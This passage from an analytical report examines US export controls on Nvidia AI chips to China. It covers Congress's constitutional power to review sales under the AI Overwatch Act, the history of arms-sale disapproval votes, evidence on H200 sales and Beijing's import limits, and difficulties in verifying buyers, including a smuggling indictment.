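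The size of the vote does not prove there was a backlash, because Mast had also won over Democrats by agreeing to ban Blackwell sales. Nobody published a count of likely votes before January 15, so the result cannot be compared with earlier support.

If the campaign hurt the bill, it more likely did so outside the committee, among members who knew less about the bill and had more reason to worry about Trump's supporters. Axios reported that the bill had "riled up the MAGA base." Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, who had a large say in whether the full House would vote on it, had not taken a position by January 21. The posts may have made him more cautious, though Sacks's opposition would have been reason enough. The posts did not stop the bill, which by July was a candidate for inclusion in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA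 ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office.

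## Whether Congress may review chip sales, and whether review would work

Several of the January posts against the AI Overwatch Act claimed that it would take away Trump's constitutional authority. The posts were too short to argue the point properly, but an argument does lie behind them:

1. The Constitution gives the president control of foreign affairs.
2. Selling advanced chips to China is a matter of foreign affairs.
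3. A bill that lets Congress stop those sales therefore takes away power that belongs to the president.

Hardly anyone would dispute the second step, since Trump announced the H200 sales together with Xi Jinping's reaction to them. The first step is weak. In Ryan Fournier's version, which Model Republic quoted, the commander in chief "has ultimate authority on foreign affairs," but he does not have ultimate authority over foreign trade.

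### Whose power it is

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations," and an export license is permission to trade. The president has his own foreign-affairs powers under Article II, such as commanding the armed forces and negotiating with other governments. But Nvidia's sale of chips to a Chinese cloud company doesn't involve military command, and a president who offers export licenses in trade talks is using authority that Congress gave him by law.

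Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, notes that Congress has passed four comprehensive laws on dual-use exports since 1949. The current one is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). He quotes the Congressional Research Service's statement that Congress has "delegated to the executive branch some of its express constitutional authority" over foreign commerce. Congress did so because officials can judge individual exports faster and in more detail than it can.

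Mast's bill would amend ECRA itself, so Congress would be changing the terms on which it delegates its own power. Trump would not lose any power that the Constitution reserves for him. The opponents are right that he would have less freedom to approve chip sales than he has now, and people can reasonably object to that as policy.

Jensen Huang's objection that Commerce should be the only authority also has less precedent than he implied. Commerce already has to notify Congress before it issues some licenses, including certain licenses for semiautomatic firearms worth $4 million or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024). It has similar duties for major military equipment on its control list. Mast would extend this practice to chip sales, a much larger and more contested business.

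### Why the bill uses a joint resolution

Congress once had a stronger way to stop arms sales. In 1974 it required the president to report any arms offer worth $25 million or more, and gave itself 20 days to block the sale by concurrent resolution. Such a resolution needs a majority in each house but does not go to the president, so he cannot veto it. The 1976 law that became the Arms Export Control Act (AECA) extended the period to 30 days.

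The Supreme Court undermined this arrangement in 1983 with *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case. Immigration law had allowed one house of Congress to overturn an official's decision to let a foreigner stay in the country. The Court ruled that this violated the separation of powers, because Congress must send any measure with legal force to the president to sign or veto. Congress responded in 1986 by amending the AECA to require a joint resolution, which goes to the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022).

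Mast's bill follows the 1986 model. Khawam points out that no court has struck down the AECA's procedure on constitutional grounds. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Congress has never used the procedure to stop a sale, so no exporter has had a blocked sale to sue over. The better argument is that an enacted joint resolution is a law, so if Congress can regulate exports by law, it can also block a single export that way.

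The AECA's review procedure is not a precedent for the parts of the bill that would restrict Trump most, such as the ban on Blackwell sales. Khawam offers two others:

- **Arms for state sponsors of terrorism.** Section 40 of the AECA forbids these exports outright. The president can waive the ban, but only by notifying Congress and finding that the sale is essential to national security. The Blackwell ban has no waiver, so it is stricter.
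- **Commercial satellites.** In 1998, Congress was worried that American technology was reaching China. It used the annual defense bill to reclassify commercial satellites as "defense articles" and moved control of their export from Commerce to the State Department.

The satellite law is the closer match. It reversed an executive effort to loosen controls on a commercial technology, also out of concern about China. It went further than Mast would in one respect, because it took licensing away from Commerce, and he would leave Commerce in charge of chip licenses. The law is good evidence that Congress can overrule a president on high-tech exports, but it isn't evidence for or against a ban on Blackwell sales.

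### Could Hakeem Jeffries block or approve a sale?

Eyal Yakoby wrote in January that the bill would give House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries "veto power over Trump's China strategy" if Democrats won the House.

Democrats have since won the House. They had at least 258 of the 435 seats by November 22, according to Associated Press' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026), and 260 by December 5, with a couple of races undecided. They also won the Senate, according to CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026). From January 2027, the Senate will have 54 Democrats, two independents who side with them, and 44 Republicans.

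Jeffries could not block a sale by himself, because both houses would have to pass a resolution against it, and Trump could veto that resolution. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Trump could therefore save any sale with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

The table shows how many Republicans would have to side with a united Democratic Party at each stage. It counts the two independent senators as Democrats.

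| Vote | Votes needed | Democrats before the election | Republicans needed | Democrats from January 2027 | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, to pass | 218 | 214 | 4 | 260 | 0 |
| Senate, to pass | 51 | 47 | 4 | 56 | 0 |
| House, to override | 290 | 214 | 76 | 260 | 30 |
| Senate, to override | 67 | 47 | 20 | 56 | 11 |

The election matters most at the first stage. Until now, Democrats have needed a few Republican votes to pass a resolution, and Republican leaders have decided what reaches the floor. In the new Congress, Democrats would have enough votes to pass one alone, and Trump would have to defend the sale publicly with a veto.

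The Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill. The AECA avoids this by limiting debate on a disapproval resolution to ten hours. Mast's original bill also had a fast-track procedure, but his June 2026 version does not. If that version became law, Democrats would probably need four Republican senators just to get a resolution to Trump's desk.

An override would remain unlikely because it would take a quarter of the Republican senators, and only three Republicans sponsored U.S. Congress' *S. 4456* (2026), the Senate version of the bill, when Jim Banks introduced it in April. More would probably vote for the bill than sponsored it, as happened in Mast's committee. But supporting a review procedure is easier than voting against a president of your own party on a particular sale.

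Laura Loomer's claim that Jeffries could "greenlight" sales is further from the truth, since the bill would not let Congress grant licenses. Commerce would have to refuse a Blackwell license even if Jeffries supported it. Changing that would require a new law, which would again need the Senate and either Trump's signature or a veto override.

A bill introduced in August 2025 by Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, would have come closer to what the influencers described. According to the bill-summary site Congress.wiki, it would require both Commerce's approval and a joint resolution from Congress before advanced chips could be shipped to China, with a few narrow exceptions. The House could stop a sale by never holding a vote, so whoever controlled the House would have something very like a veto. Under Mast's bill, a sale could go ahead if Congress did nothing.

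Democrats will, however, gain control of the committees, so Mast will lose his chairmanship in January. Gregory Meeks would ordinarily succeed him, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, would be in line to lead the other committee that receives notice of chip sales. Meeks has used the arms-sales procedure before, introducing two resolutions in January 2021 to block sales of munitions to Saudi Arabia.

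### Fifty years of arms-sale votes

FDD Action (2026) says the bill would apply "the same oversight process used since 1976 for arms sales." Congress has never stopped a sale with that process, despite about 300 resolutions of disapproval by Khawam's count.

The total makes Congress look more persistent than it has been. The Congressional Research Service had identified 274 resolutions by May 2022, and its list shows that senators introduced 61 of them on a single day, September 7, 1976. Some of those were duplicates, and none passed. There have been only a few serious contests, and in most of them Congress got something even though it failed to block the sale:

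| Year | Proposed sale | What Congress did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Radar aircraft and missiles to Saudi Arabia | The House voted against it, 301 to 111; the Senate rejected the resolution, 48 to 52 | Reagan made written commitments about the sale, which Congress later made a condition of delivery |
| 1985 | Arms to Jordan | Passed a joint resolution that became law | Reagan postponed the sale until at least early 1986 |
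| 1986 | Missiles to Saudi Arabia | Both houses voted against it, but the Senate failed to override a veto | The sale went ahead without the Stinger missiles |
| 2016 | F-16 fighters to Pakistan | An attempt to force a vote failed, but members objected to US funding | The US told Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer expired |
| 2019 | Arms to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan | Passed three resolutions, but the Senate failed to override Trump's vetoes | Congress failed to stop the transfers |

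Congress came closest to blocking a sale in 1986. The Senate first opposed the missile sale by 73 to 22, well over two-thirds of those voting. Reagan vetoed the resolution, but the same day he promised to drop the Stingers, the most controversial part of the sale. That concession won him the last few votes he needed, and the override failed in the Senate with 66 votes, one too few. Although Congress lost the vote, it kept 200 Stingers and 600 reloads out of the deal.

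Trump conceded much less in 2019. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, declared an emergency, which allowed the administration to skip the review period for 22 arms transfers. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, and the House passed three of them. Trump vetoed those three, and the Senate failed to override him. Because Trump would also be the first president to deal with Mast's law, 2019 is probably a better guide than 1986.

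Congress could also run out of time to override a veto. Mast's bill would normally give it 30 days. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide whether to veto a measure, so he could use up about a third of that period by waiting. The Senate's attempt to override Trump in 2019 came 66 days after Pompeo's declaration. In 1986, both houses had voted against the missile sale within 29 days of Reagan's proposal, but the override vote came on day 58. If Congress took that long under Mast's bill, Commerce could issue the license weeks before the override vote.

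Congress has a second chance to stop an arms sale, because it can pass a law to change or cancel the sale at any time before delivery. Fighter jets can take years to build, so Congress has time to act. It would have much less time with chips, which a company could ship from stock soon after getting a license.

### The private talks behind the votes

Khawam thinks most of the oversight happens in private, before the votes. He calls the formal process a "backstop" and argues that the earlier work matters more.

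Since 1976, the executive branch has told Congress about major arms sales informally before sending the official notice. The State Department now does this 20 to 40 days in advance, depending on the weapon and the country. Committee staff can ask for classified briefings, look into who will use the weapons, and raise objections. If the chair or the senior minority member of a responsible committee places a "hold" on the sale, the department usually waits and tries to settle the problem before sending the official notice.

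No law requires this practice, but Khawam argues that it has lasted because it suits both branches. The administration avoids a public fight that could embarrass a foreign partner and gives Congress less reason to pass tougher laws. Lawmakers get a chance to change a sale without holding a vote. The Congressional Research Service found that opposition expressed in consultations has affected the timing and contents of some sales, and may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others.

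This plausibly explains how a procedure that has never blocked a sale could still matter, but it is hard to check because the consultations are confidential. A president who drops a sale may have done so because of Congress or because the buyer lost interest.

A hold works only while the administration chooses to respect it. In February 2025, the Trump administration formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee hold. Congress could not legally enforce the hold and could only try to pass a joint resolution. Khawam warns that making holds legally binding could raise constitutional concerns. Under *Chadha*, one house cannot block an executive decision by itself, so a committee chair presumably can't either.

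Mast's bill does not create a stage for informal talks on chip sales, and Khawam doubts that one would develop. The arms-sale practice depends on cooperation, but this bill is meant to constrain an administration that disagrees with it. Without earlier talks, Congress would have a few weeks to judge a complicated sale, and might have to either let it through unexamined or block it on incomplete information. Senate Banking, one of the two committees, would also be new to this kind of review, because arms-sale notices go to Senate Foreign Relations.

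Khawam may be too pessimistic about the administration's incentives, at least after the election. He was writing in March 2026, when Republicans controlled both houses. Starting in January, the administration will need Democratic votes for almost any law it wants, and the likely chairs of both committees support the bill. In *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026), CBS News expected a clash with the administration over oversight. Officials might prefer to discuss a chip sale privately with Meeks and Warren rather than defend it at a hearing. But the two might oppose every H200 sale, which would leave Commerce little reason to consult them.

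Publicity could make a difference even without cooperation. Khawam notes that formal notice reveals a decision while there is still time to argue about it. An administration can easily defend most arms sales as help for a friendly country. A series of chip sales to China would be harder to defend, especially if the file included a dissent from the director of national intelligence.

This record weakens the strongest argument on each side. If Congress can almost never stop a sale, the review procedure takes little power away from Trump. It also gives Mast little protection against sales he considers dangerous, so he has to rely on the ban, the freeze and the certifications, which are not part of the model his supporters cite.

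### Would a ban be better than review?

Khawam supports congressional oversight but has doubts about a flat ban on the most powerful chips. He sees a strong case for putting Blackwell through the same notice procedure as the H200, with informal holds and no emergency waiver.

He has two main reasons. The first is that a ban reflects what lawmakers thought about a threat when they passed it. If the technology changes, the ban can survive because Congress doesn't get around to repealing it. He thinks the AECA has lasted 50 years partly because it sets out a process for making decisions rather than the decisions. His second reason is political. Under review, an administration can quietly withdraw a sale when it learns that Congress would object, whereas a ban timed to last for most of Trump's term signals distrust and invites resistance.

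The bill lets Commerce revise the thresholds eventually. In July, an item posted by Senator Banks's office (2026) reported that a Senate version would shorten the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months. A shorter ban would be less likely to become outdated, but China also wouldn't have to wait as long.

The bigger difficulty for Khawam's proposal is that review, by his own account, depends on an administration that treats Congress's objections as legitimate. He concedes that the bill's drafters probably felt they could not assume this. If Trump decided to sell Blackwell chips under a review procedure, 34 senators would be enough to stop Congress from overriding his veto and blocking the sale. Under a ban, he would first have to persuade both houses to change the law.

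The choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Commerce can later approve a sale it wrongly refused, but it can't undo a sale once the chips are in China. That favors a ban on the most powerful chips, unless refusing sales would permanently send Chinese customers to Huawei, as Sacks fears.

### What would settle the question

The constitutional question is nearly settled, because the commerce power and the satellite law leave opponents few arguments. A court could still rule on the question directly if Congress blocked a sale and the exporter sued.

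Whether review would work is much less certain. Counting failed resolutions won't settle it, because the best case for review rests on sales that presidents changed or never proposed. If the bill became law, the most useful evidence would be a comparison of the licenses Commerce first planned to grant with those it finally issued. If Commerce regularly reduced orders, added conditions or withdrew licenses after the committees objected, Khawam's account of arms sales would hold for chips too. If it issued every license unchanged once the waiting period ended, review would be little more than a delay. No one outside the administration could make this comparison unless the administration shared its early plans with the committees, which the bill does not require.

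## Whether chip sales keep China dependent or help it catch up

David Sacks and Matt Pottinger predict different effects from selling American chips to China. The H20 and H200 sales since July 2025 provide some evidence about both predictions, but Beijing limited that evidence by keeping most of the chips out.

### What each of them should expect to see

If Sacks is right, Chinese companies that can buy American chips should keep buying them even when Huawei offers an alternative, and Huawei should grow more slowly than under a ban. If Pottinger is right, the extra chips should relieve a shortage and help Chinese companies build better models sooner.

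Both could be right, since an H200 sold to Alibaba could improve Alibaba's models and also cost Huawei an order.

Khawam notes that Chinese chipmakers trail in design and also cannot make as many advanced chips as China's AI companies want. This shortage makes Sacks's forecast harder to defend. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's H200s go to customers Huawei could not have supplied, and Huawei would lose orders to Nvidia only once it had chips to spare. Even during the shortage, American chips could still slow Huawei down by giving developers less reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips.

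### How much computing power the sales could add

Khawam estimates that the January rule permits sales of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents to China. An H200-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so a chip half as powerful as an H200 counts as half of one. The estimate is based on the rule's cap of 50 percent of US sales, which implies US sales of about 1.8 million H200-equivalents. Its accuracy depends on that sales figure, and Nvidia's quarterly results give revenue, not the number of each chip sold.

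Khawam puts the total at roughly twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026, which implies an expected output of about 450,000 H200-equivalents that year. However, the cap is a running total, while Chinese factories make new chips every year. If American customers switch from the H200 to newer chips, the cap will barely rise, while China's output can keep growing. The sales could therefore give China about two years' worth of domestic production at the 2026 rate, but they would not double its supply every year.

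Khawam thought in March that 900,000 H200s would be enough to train models at least as good as the leading American ones at the time. But American companies were also adding chips. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the 900,000 H200s would cost $22.5 billion. Nvidia reported nearly five times as much in data-center revenue, $107.6 billion, for the three months to October 25, 2026, and much of that was for newer chips that do more work per dollar. The full allowance could help a few Chinese developers a great deal and still leave China far behind in total computing power.

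### How short of chips China is

At a summit hosted by Tsinghua University in January, Alibaba's top AI scientist said there was at most a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would become the world's leading AI company within five years, mainly because of a lack of computing power. Another Chinese scientist, whom Pottinger quoted to Congress, said the gap with the United States "might even be widening."

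These statements should be discounted somewhat, because Pottinger chose them to support his case and a company that wants its government to approve imports has a reason to stress how badly it needs them. But the companies have also tried to buy chips. Khawam reports that Chinese firms expressed demand for millions of them, worth tens of billions of dollars.

By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Sellers wanted more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips, which the United States still bars.

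EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that the server's asking price doesn't prove anyone paid it, but also reports an actual purchase. In October a Chinese university bought two H200 cards for 437,350 yuan each, about $65,000. Buyers were evidently willing to pay a lot for a chip that American officials had called outdated a year before.

### How Beijing limited the H20 and the H200

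Almost as soon as the U.S. administration lifted its ban on the H20 chip in July 2025, Chinese officials told domestic companies not to buy it, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks they more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and press for a better chip.

Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in August that H20 sales could reach $5 billion the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased, Fortune (2025) reported. In November, she told investors that sizable orders "never materialized," according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

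When Trump offered the much more powerful H200 in December, Chinese officials held emergency meetings and told the large technology companies to pause their orders. They later began to approve some imports, reportedly if the buyers also bought Chinese chips. In July 2026, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training, according to AsiaOne's summary of a report by The Information. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

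This division of work is probably the most important fact here. Chinese companies need American chips most for training, and Chinese chips come closest to being good enough for inference. By admitting the H200 for training only, Beijing could get much of the help that Pottinger worries about while protecting Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon from losing the customers that Sacks hoped to take from them. The arrangement also limits that help, since 200,000 chips is less than a quarter of what the January rule allows.

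Chris McGuire had called Beijing's refusal to allow imports "almost certainly a negotiating tactic," because China was so short of computing power that any American chip would be useful. The refusal of the H20 gives this some support, since a better offer followed within months. But the tactic now seems to be depriving China of a lot of computing power. AsiaOne reported on November 6, eleven months after Trump's offer, that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong waiting to enter the mainland. By Khawam's estimate, that is more computing power than all the AI chips China would make in 2026. If Beijing only wanted better terms, it would have had good reason to let more of them in while it bargained.

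AJ Kourabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis said China was trying to build up its own chip industry while getting the best foreign chips it could. That reading has held up better, and it explains why officials would let in some H200s and hold back the rest.

### How many H200s arrived, and what Nvidia earned

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in mid-July that H200s had begun to reach China in very small numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia said that H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the quarter that ended on July 26, as reported in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion in data-center revenue for the quarter, so those shipments brought in less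 than $890 million.

Sales then jumped. Caixin reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and the H200, in the quarter that ended in October. Four such quarters would come to $9.6 billion, close to the $10 billion a year that Bloomberg Intelligence had predicted for the H200. Even so, China provided only about 2 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue that quarter.

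Nvidia did not expect this money; in August it had told investors to assume no revenue from data-center processors in China that quarter. Its forecasts for China are therefore a poor guide to what it will sell there, at least when officials on both sides can change what it is able to sell within weeks.

At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion in revenue would represent roughly 96,000 H200s, and the previous quarter's revenue would add at most about 36,000. The true number could be lower if some of the money was for H20s or complete systems, or higher if Nvidia charged less. A total of around 100,000 would fit AsiaOne's other details, including one source's statement that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. That total would be about a ninth of Khawam's maximum and a little over a fifth of China's expected output for the year.

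The stockpile in Hong Kong is much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the same price, 600,000 H200s would have brought in $15 billion, more than four times the most Nvidia could have earned from H200s in China over the two quarters. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold, or had sold them to companies outside China that planned to ship them onward. The number could also be wrong, since it comes from two unnamed people. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* gave a similar figure in August, but also reported that the Chinese regulator had approved the imports under pressure from ByteDance, TikTok's owner. According to that article, the chips would have to stay in Hong Kong, where there was not enough electricity to run them. AsiaOne's sources said in November that Beijing had still not approved large imports into the mainland.

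On November 17, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia would stop shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier, and Caixin found the new management clearly more cautious about the Chinese market.

### Washington's rules and Beijing's choices

Both governments restricted sales, often at the same time, so low revenue alone doesn't tell us which one was responsible. It helps to set their decisions side by side:

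| Period | Washington | Beijing | Nvidia's sales of these chips to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Barred the H20, then began licensing it in July | Began discouraging purchases after the ban ended | No H20 revenue |
| August to October 2025 | Licensed the H20 and proposed taking 15 percent | Told companies not to buy | No large orders |
| May to July 2026 | Had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms by May | Offered limited approvals for training | Less than $890 million |
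| August to October 2026 | Continued to license the H200 | Admitted some chips but no large volumes | $2.4 billion, including any H20s |

The American ban is enough to explain most of the first period. The second period is less clear. Some Chinese customers had licenses, but the administration had not yet written its 15 percent cut into a regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that Kress raised this on the August call, so Nvidia may have lost some sales because of uncertainty in Washington. But Kress did not mention the cut in her short explanation of the missing orders that November, and Beijing's instruction to companies is the more obvious cause.

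In 2026, Washington's licensing terms delayed the first H200 shipments, Khawam reports. But by the summer, Beijing was restricting sales more than Washington was. Nvidia said in a securities filing that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the H200s its American licenses covered, according to EconoTimes. It recorded a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip in the first half of its financial year.

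The price of H200 servers is further evidence against blaming Washington alone. In October 2025 the United States did not allow the chip to be sold to China. A year later it did, but the price had tripled. If American rules had been the main obstacle, the price should have fallen. Rapidly growing demand for AI can explain part of the increase, but Beijing was also holding back a supply that could have lowered prices.

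Nvidia announced the November halt in the middle of a scandal over its chief executive and under heavy pressure from American officials. The halt therefore supports neither side, and the sales lost after that date are not evidence that Chinese customers had moved away from Nvidia.

### Did Chinese buyers stay with Nvidia?

Chinese companies mostly wanted to buy Nvidia's chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, according to AsiaOne. These cards are less powerful than the H200, and the export rules allow Nvidia to sell them. The orders were worth more than $35 billion at list price, over 14 times what Nvidia earned from Hopper chips in China in its best quarter of 2026.

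That order is probably the best evidence for Sacks. The three companies could have saved their money for Chinese chips but chose a weaker American product. The order also suggests that Huang was wrong, or at least too sweeping, when he said that China would not accept degraded chips. But orders do not always lead to deliveries, as Nvidia learned with the H20, and officials in Beijing may not want 3 million American cards doing inference work that they have set aside for Chinese processors.

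The large order is also a problem for Mast, because many weaker chips can together provide a lot of computing power for running models. Cancelling H200 licenses would do little about the order, and his bill might not cover the cards, depending partly on whether regulators considered them data-center chips.

Sacks's prediction about Huawei remains untested. Around 100,000 H200s could hardly have taken much business from Chinese chipmakers, which already had far more demand than they could meet. Beijing also guaranteed them a share of the market by steering inference work to them. If Huawei and Cambricon grew quickly in 2026, that would not prove that American sales fail to slow them, because there were few American sales.

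Dependence on Nvidia's chips has not given the United States leverage over the Chinese government. Chinese developers may prefer Nvidia's chips and software, but their government decides which chips they can import, and it has shown that it will let them go short. Threatening to cut off the chips is a weak way to influence officials who already refuse most of them.

### Huang's defense and the reply from AEI

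Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, and eight days later he defended licensed sales before members of two House committees, including Mast's. In prepared remarks quoted by EconoTimes, Huang said that shutting out American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market where it could build its scale, technology and standards. He compared this with 5G mobile networks and said the United States could not again "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China."

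His argument is strongest when applied to the next several years. Huawei may be unable to meet demand today, but with guaranteed customers it can invest in new factories and improve its software. Developers with no alternative will find and fix the problems with its chips. Once those chips work well, Huawei can sell them abroad. A small number of Nvidia sales now might be worthwhile if they kept Chinese programmers working with American software.

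Beijing already protects Huawei's market, as Nvidia acknowledges in its own filing, and this weakens his argument. Even if Washington removes its restrictions, it can't make China buy American chips. The 5G comparison is also loose, because the United States had no leading maker of mobile network equipment when Huawei rose, but now has the world's leading maker of AI chips.

Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, summed up the opposing view in the title of his November 16 essay, *You Can't Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab*. Beijing's handling of the H200 fits his description of a buyer that wants its own supply. Such a buyer will purchase American chips until it can make its own, and may use them to reach that point sooner.

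Chinese officials have said much the same. Pottinger's quotation about importing in order to catch up came from Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Wei told Chinese state media in January that even with Nvidia's chips, "our determination to pursue independent innovation will remain unwavering." He expected China to eventually draw level or take the lead. As public statements by an industry representative, these remarks could be partly for show, but they are consistent with Beijing's limits on imports.

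A week after Scissors's first essay, *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit." Anthropic's Dario Amodei would restrict more than the H200. In a July statement quoted by EconoTimes, he opposed selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Restricting equipment matters if factories limit China's chip supply, because equipment would raise Chinese output every year, while a shipment of chips adds to the supply only once.

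Critics who say the H200 would greatly help China catch up have to explain why Beijing seems willing to leave hundreds of thousands of them in storage. Chinese officials may be making a mistake, or they may judge that relying on American chips would hurt China more in the long run than going without them. If the second explanation is right, they partly share Sacks's belief that the chips create dependence, and are keeping them out for that reason.

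### What Chinese analysts expect

*US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, gives a Chinese view of Nvidia's halt. The newspaper usually plays down the effect of American controls, so the difficulties it admits are notable.

Chen Jing, a vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the paper that the H20s and H200s already in China could support companies' current operations for another 6 to 12 months, but that companies would have trouble when they needed larger clusters to train their next flagship models. Chen said training requires thousands or even tens of thousands of chips to work together for months without failing, and a company that changes hardware at that scale must also adapt its software. By this standard, the 10,000 or so H200s that several companies received would be enough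 for a serious training cluster, so Beijing's small approvals are more useful than they appear from the totals.

Chen was more confident about inference, where Huawei's Ascend processors and Cambricon's chips can already handle many tasks. In June, Huawei and a regional unit of China Mobile tested an Ascend system on a live telecom network. The system handled long inputs, such as the accumulated text of a conversation. This needs high memory bandwidth, one of the H200's strengths. Global Times gave no results from the test, so its report shows that Huawei is trying to compete in this kind of work but not how well its system performs.

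Both American camps can find support in Chen's remarks. Pottinger could point to the difficulty of training without Nvidia, and Huang to Chen's warning that developers cut off from Nvidia will put their effort into Chinese hardware, and that Nvidia's software advantage will weaken once their models run reliably on other chips.

Another of the paper's experts, the former trade official Huo Jianguo, blamed Washington's inconsistency, saying the United States eases its controls for a while and then revokes the licenses. Sacks's strategy probably needed several years of steady sales to work, and neither government was likely to allow them.

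### The evidence still missing

So far the evidence supports Pottinger on the shortage and counts against Sacks on leverage. There is little evidence on whether steady American sales would slow Huawei, the question that matters most in the long run.

Figures for Huawei's and Cambricon's output would help settle the question if they measured computing power and not just the number of chips or revenue. Figures for unsold stock would help more. If Huawei had chips left over while its customers were buying from Nvidia, American sales would be taking its business, as Sacks hoped, but if it had a long waiting list, those sales would mostly be adding to China's total computing power.

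Nvidia's halt could also test how much China needs the H200s. If it lasts and Chen's estimate is right, Chinese developers will start to run short of chips between May and November 2027. Long delays to their next models would support Pottinger and show that Washington had more leverage than Beijing's behavior suggested. If the developers moved their training to Ascend chips without much delay, the H200s would have been less important to China than either American camp believed.

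The result could be hard to interpret because Beijing might release the chips in Hong Kong, or Nvidia might resume shipments now that Huang is back. On November 16, the United States also announced that overseas data centers would in some cases need a license to rent computing power to Chinese companies, so a developer that fell behind in 2027 might have lost its rented chips abroad as well as its supply at home. It may be more useful to compare Chinese companies that received 10,000 H200s in 2026 with similar companies that did not, to see whether the first group trains better models and goes on to buy fewer chips from Huawei.

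## Whether licenses and company checks keep chips from the wrong users

Jensen Huang argued in January 2026 that one government authority over chip exports was enough, while Brian Mast wanted Congress to check its work. Who is right depends partly on how well the Commerce Department and the companies it relies on for information can tell who ends up using a chip. By December, Huang had told the Senate under oath that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, and prosecutors had charged three people over servers allegedly meant for a former Nvidia customer.

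### Checking a buyer inside China

The January rule relies heavily on what Chinese buyers report about themselves. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that the rule's certifications face "significant verification challenges," Khawam reports. A buyer can move chips once they are in China, and the most likely buyers have documented relationships with the Chinese military.

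An inspector could in principle detect whether chips had been moved elsewhere by visiting a data center and counting them. Remote use is harder to detect, because if a Chinese cloud company rents its H200s to a military laboratory, the chips stay in the building and the inspector would find none missing. The seller must list certain remote users, but it gets their names from the buyer.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the rule shows that no policy of selling AI chips to China can be permissive, workable, enforceable and safe at once. If BIS insisted on seeing a Chinese cloud company's user records before each shipment, it could enforce its conditions, but Beijing would probably refuse and Nvidia would sell very little. If BIS took the buyer's word instead, Nvidia could sell a lot, but the conditions would protect nobody.

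McGuire proposes selling China no AI chips at all. That would remove the need to check licensed buyers, but officials would still have to enforce the ban. American officials were already investigating suspected diversion in 2024, when US rules effectively barred exports of the best AI chips to China.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the rule by saying that Nvidia would have to live with its detailed terms. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the administration simply gave Nvidia what it wanted. It doesn't answer Egan and Sanders, because a strict condition does little if nobody can tell whether the buyer has kept it. Nvidia has a reason to choose its buyers carefully, since it could lose future licenses after a scandal, but the strength of that reason depends on how likely it thinks BIS is to catch a buyer that cheats.

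### What prosecutors say about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought AI chips from Nvidia until June 2025, is now part of a criminal case that began with charges against other people. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that it had charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun over servers worth billions of dollars. Liaw cofounded Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips.

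On December 8, prosecutors added a Chinese national, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, as a defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. This appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*.

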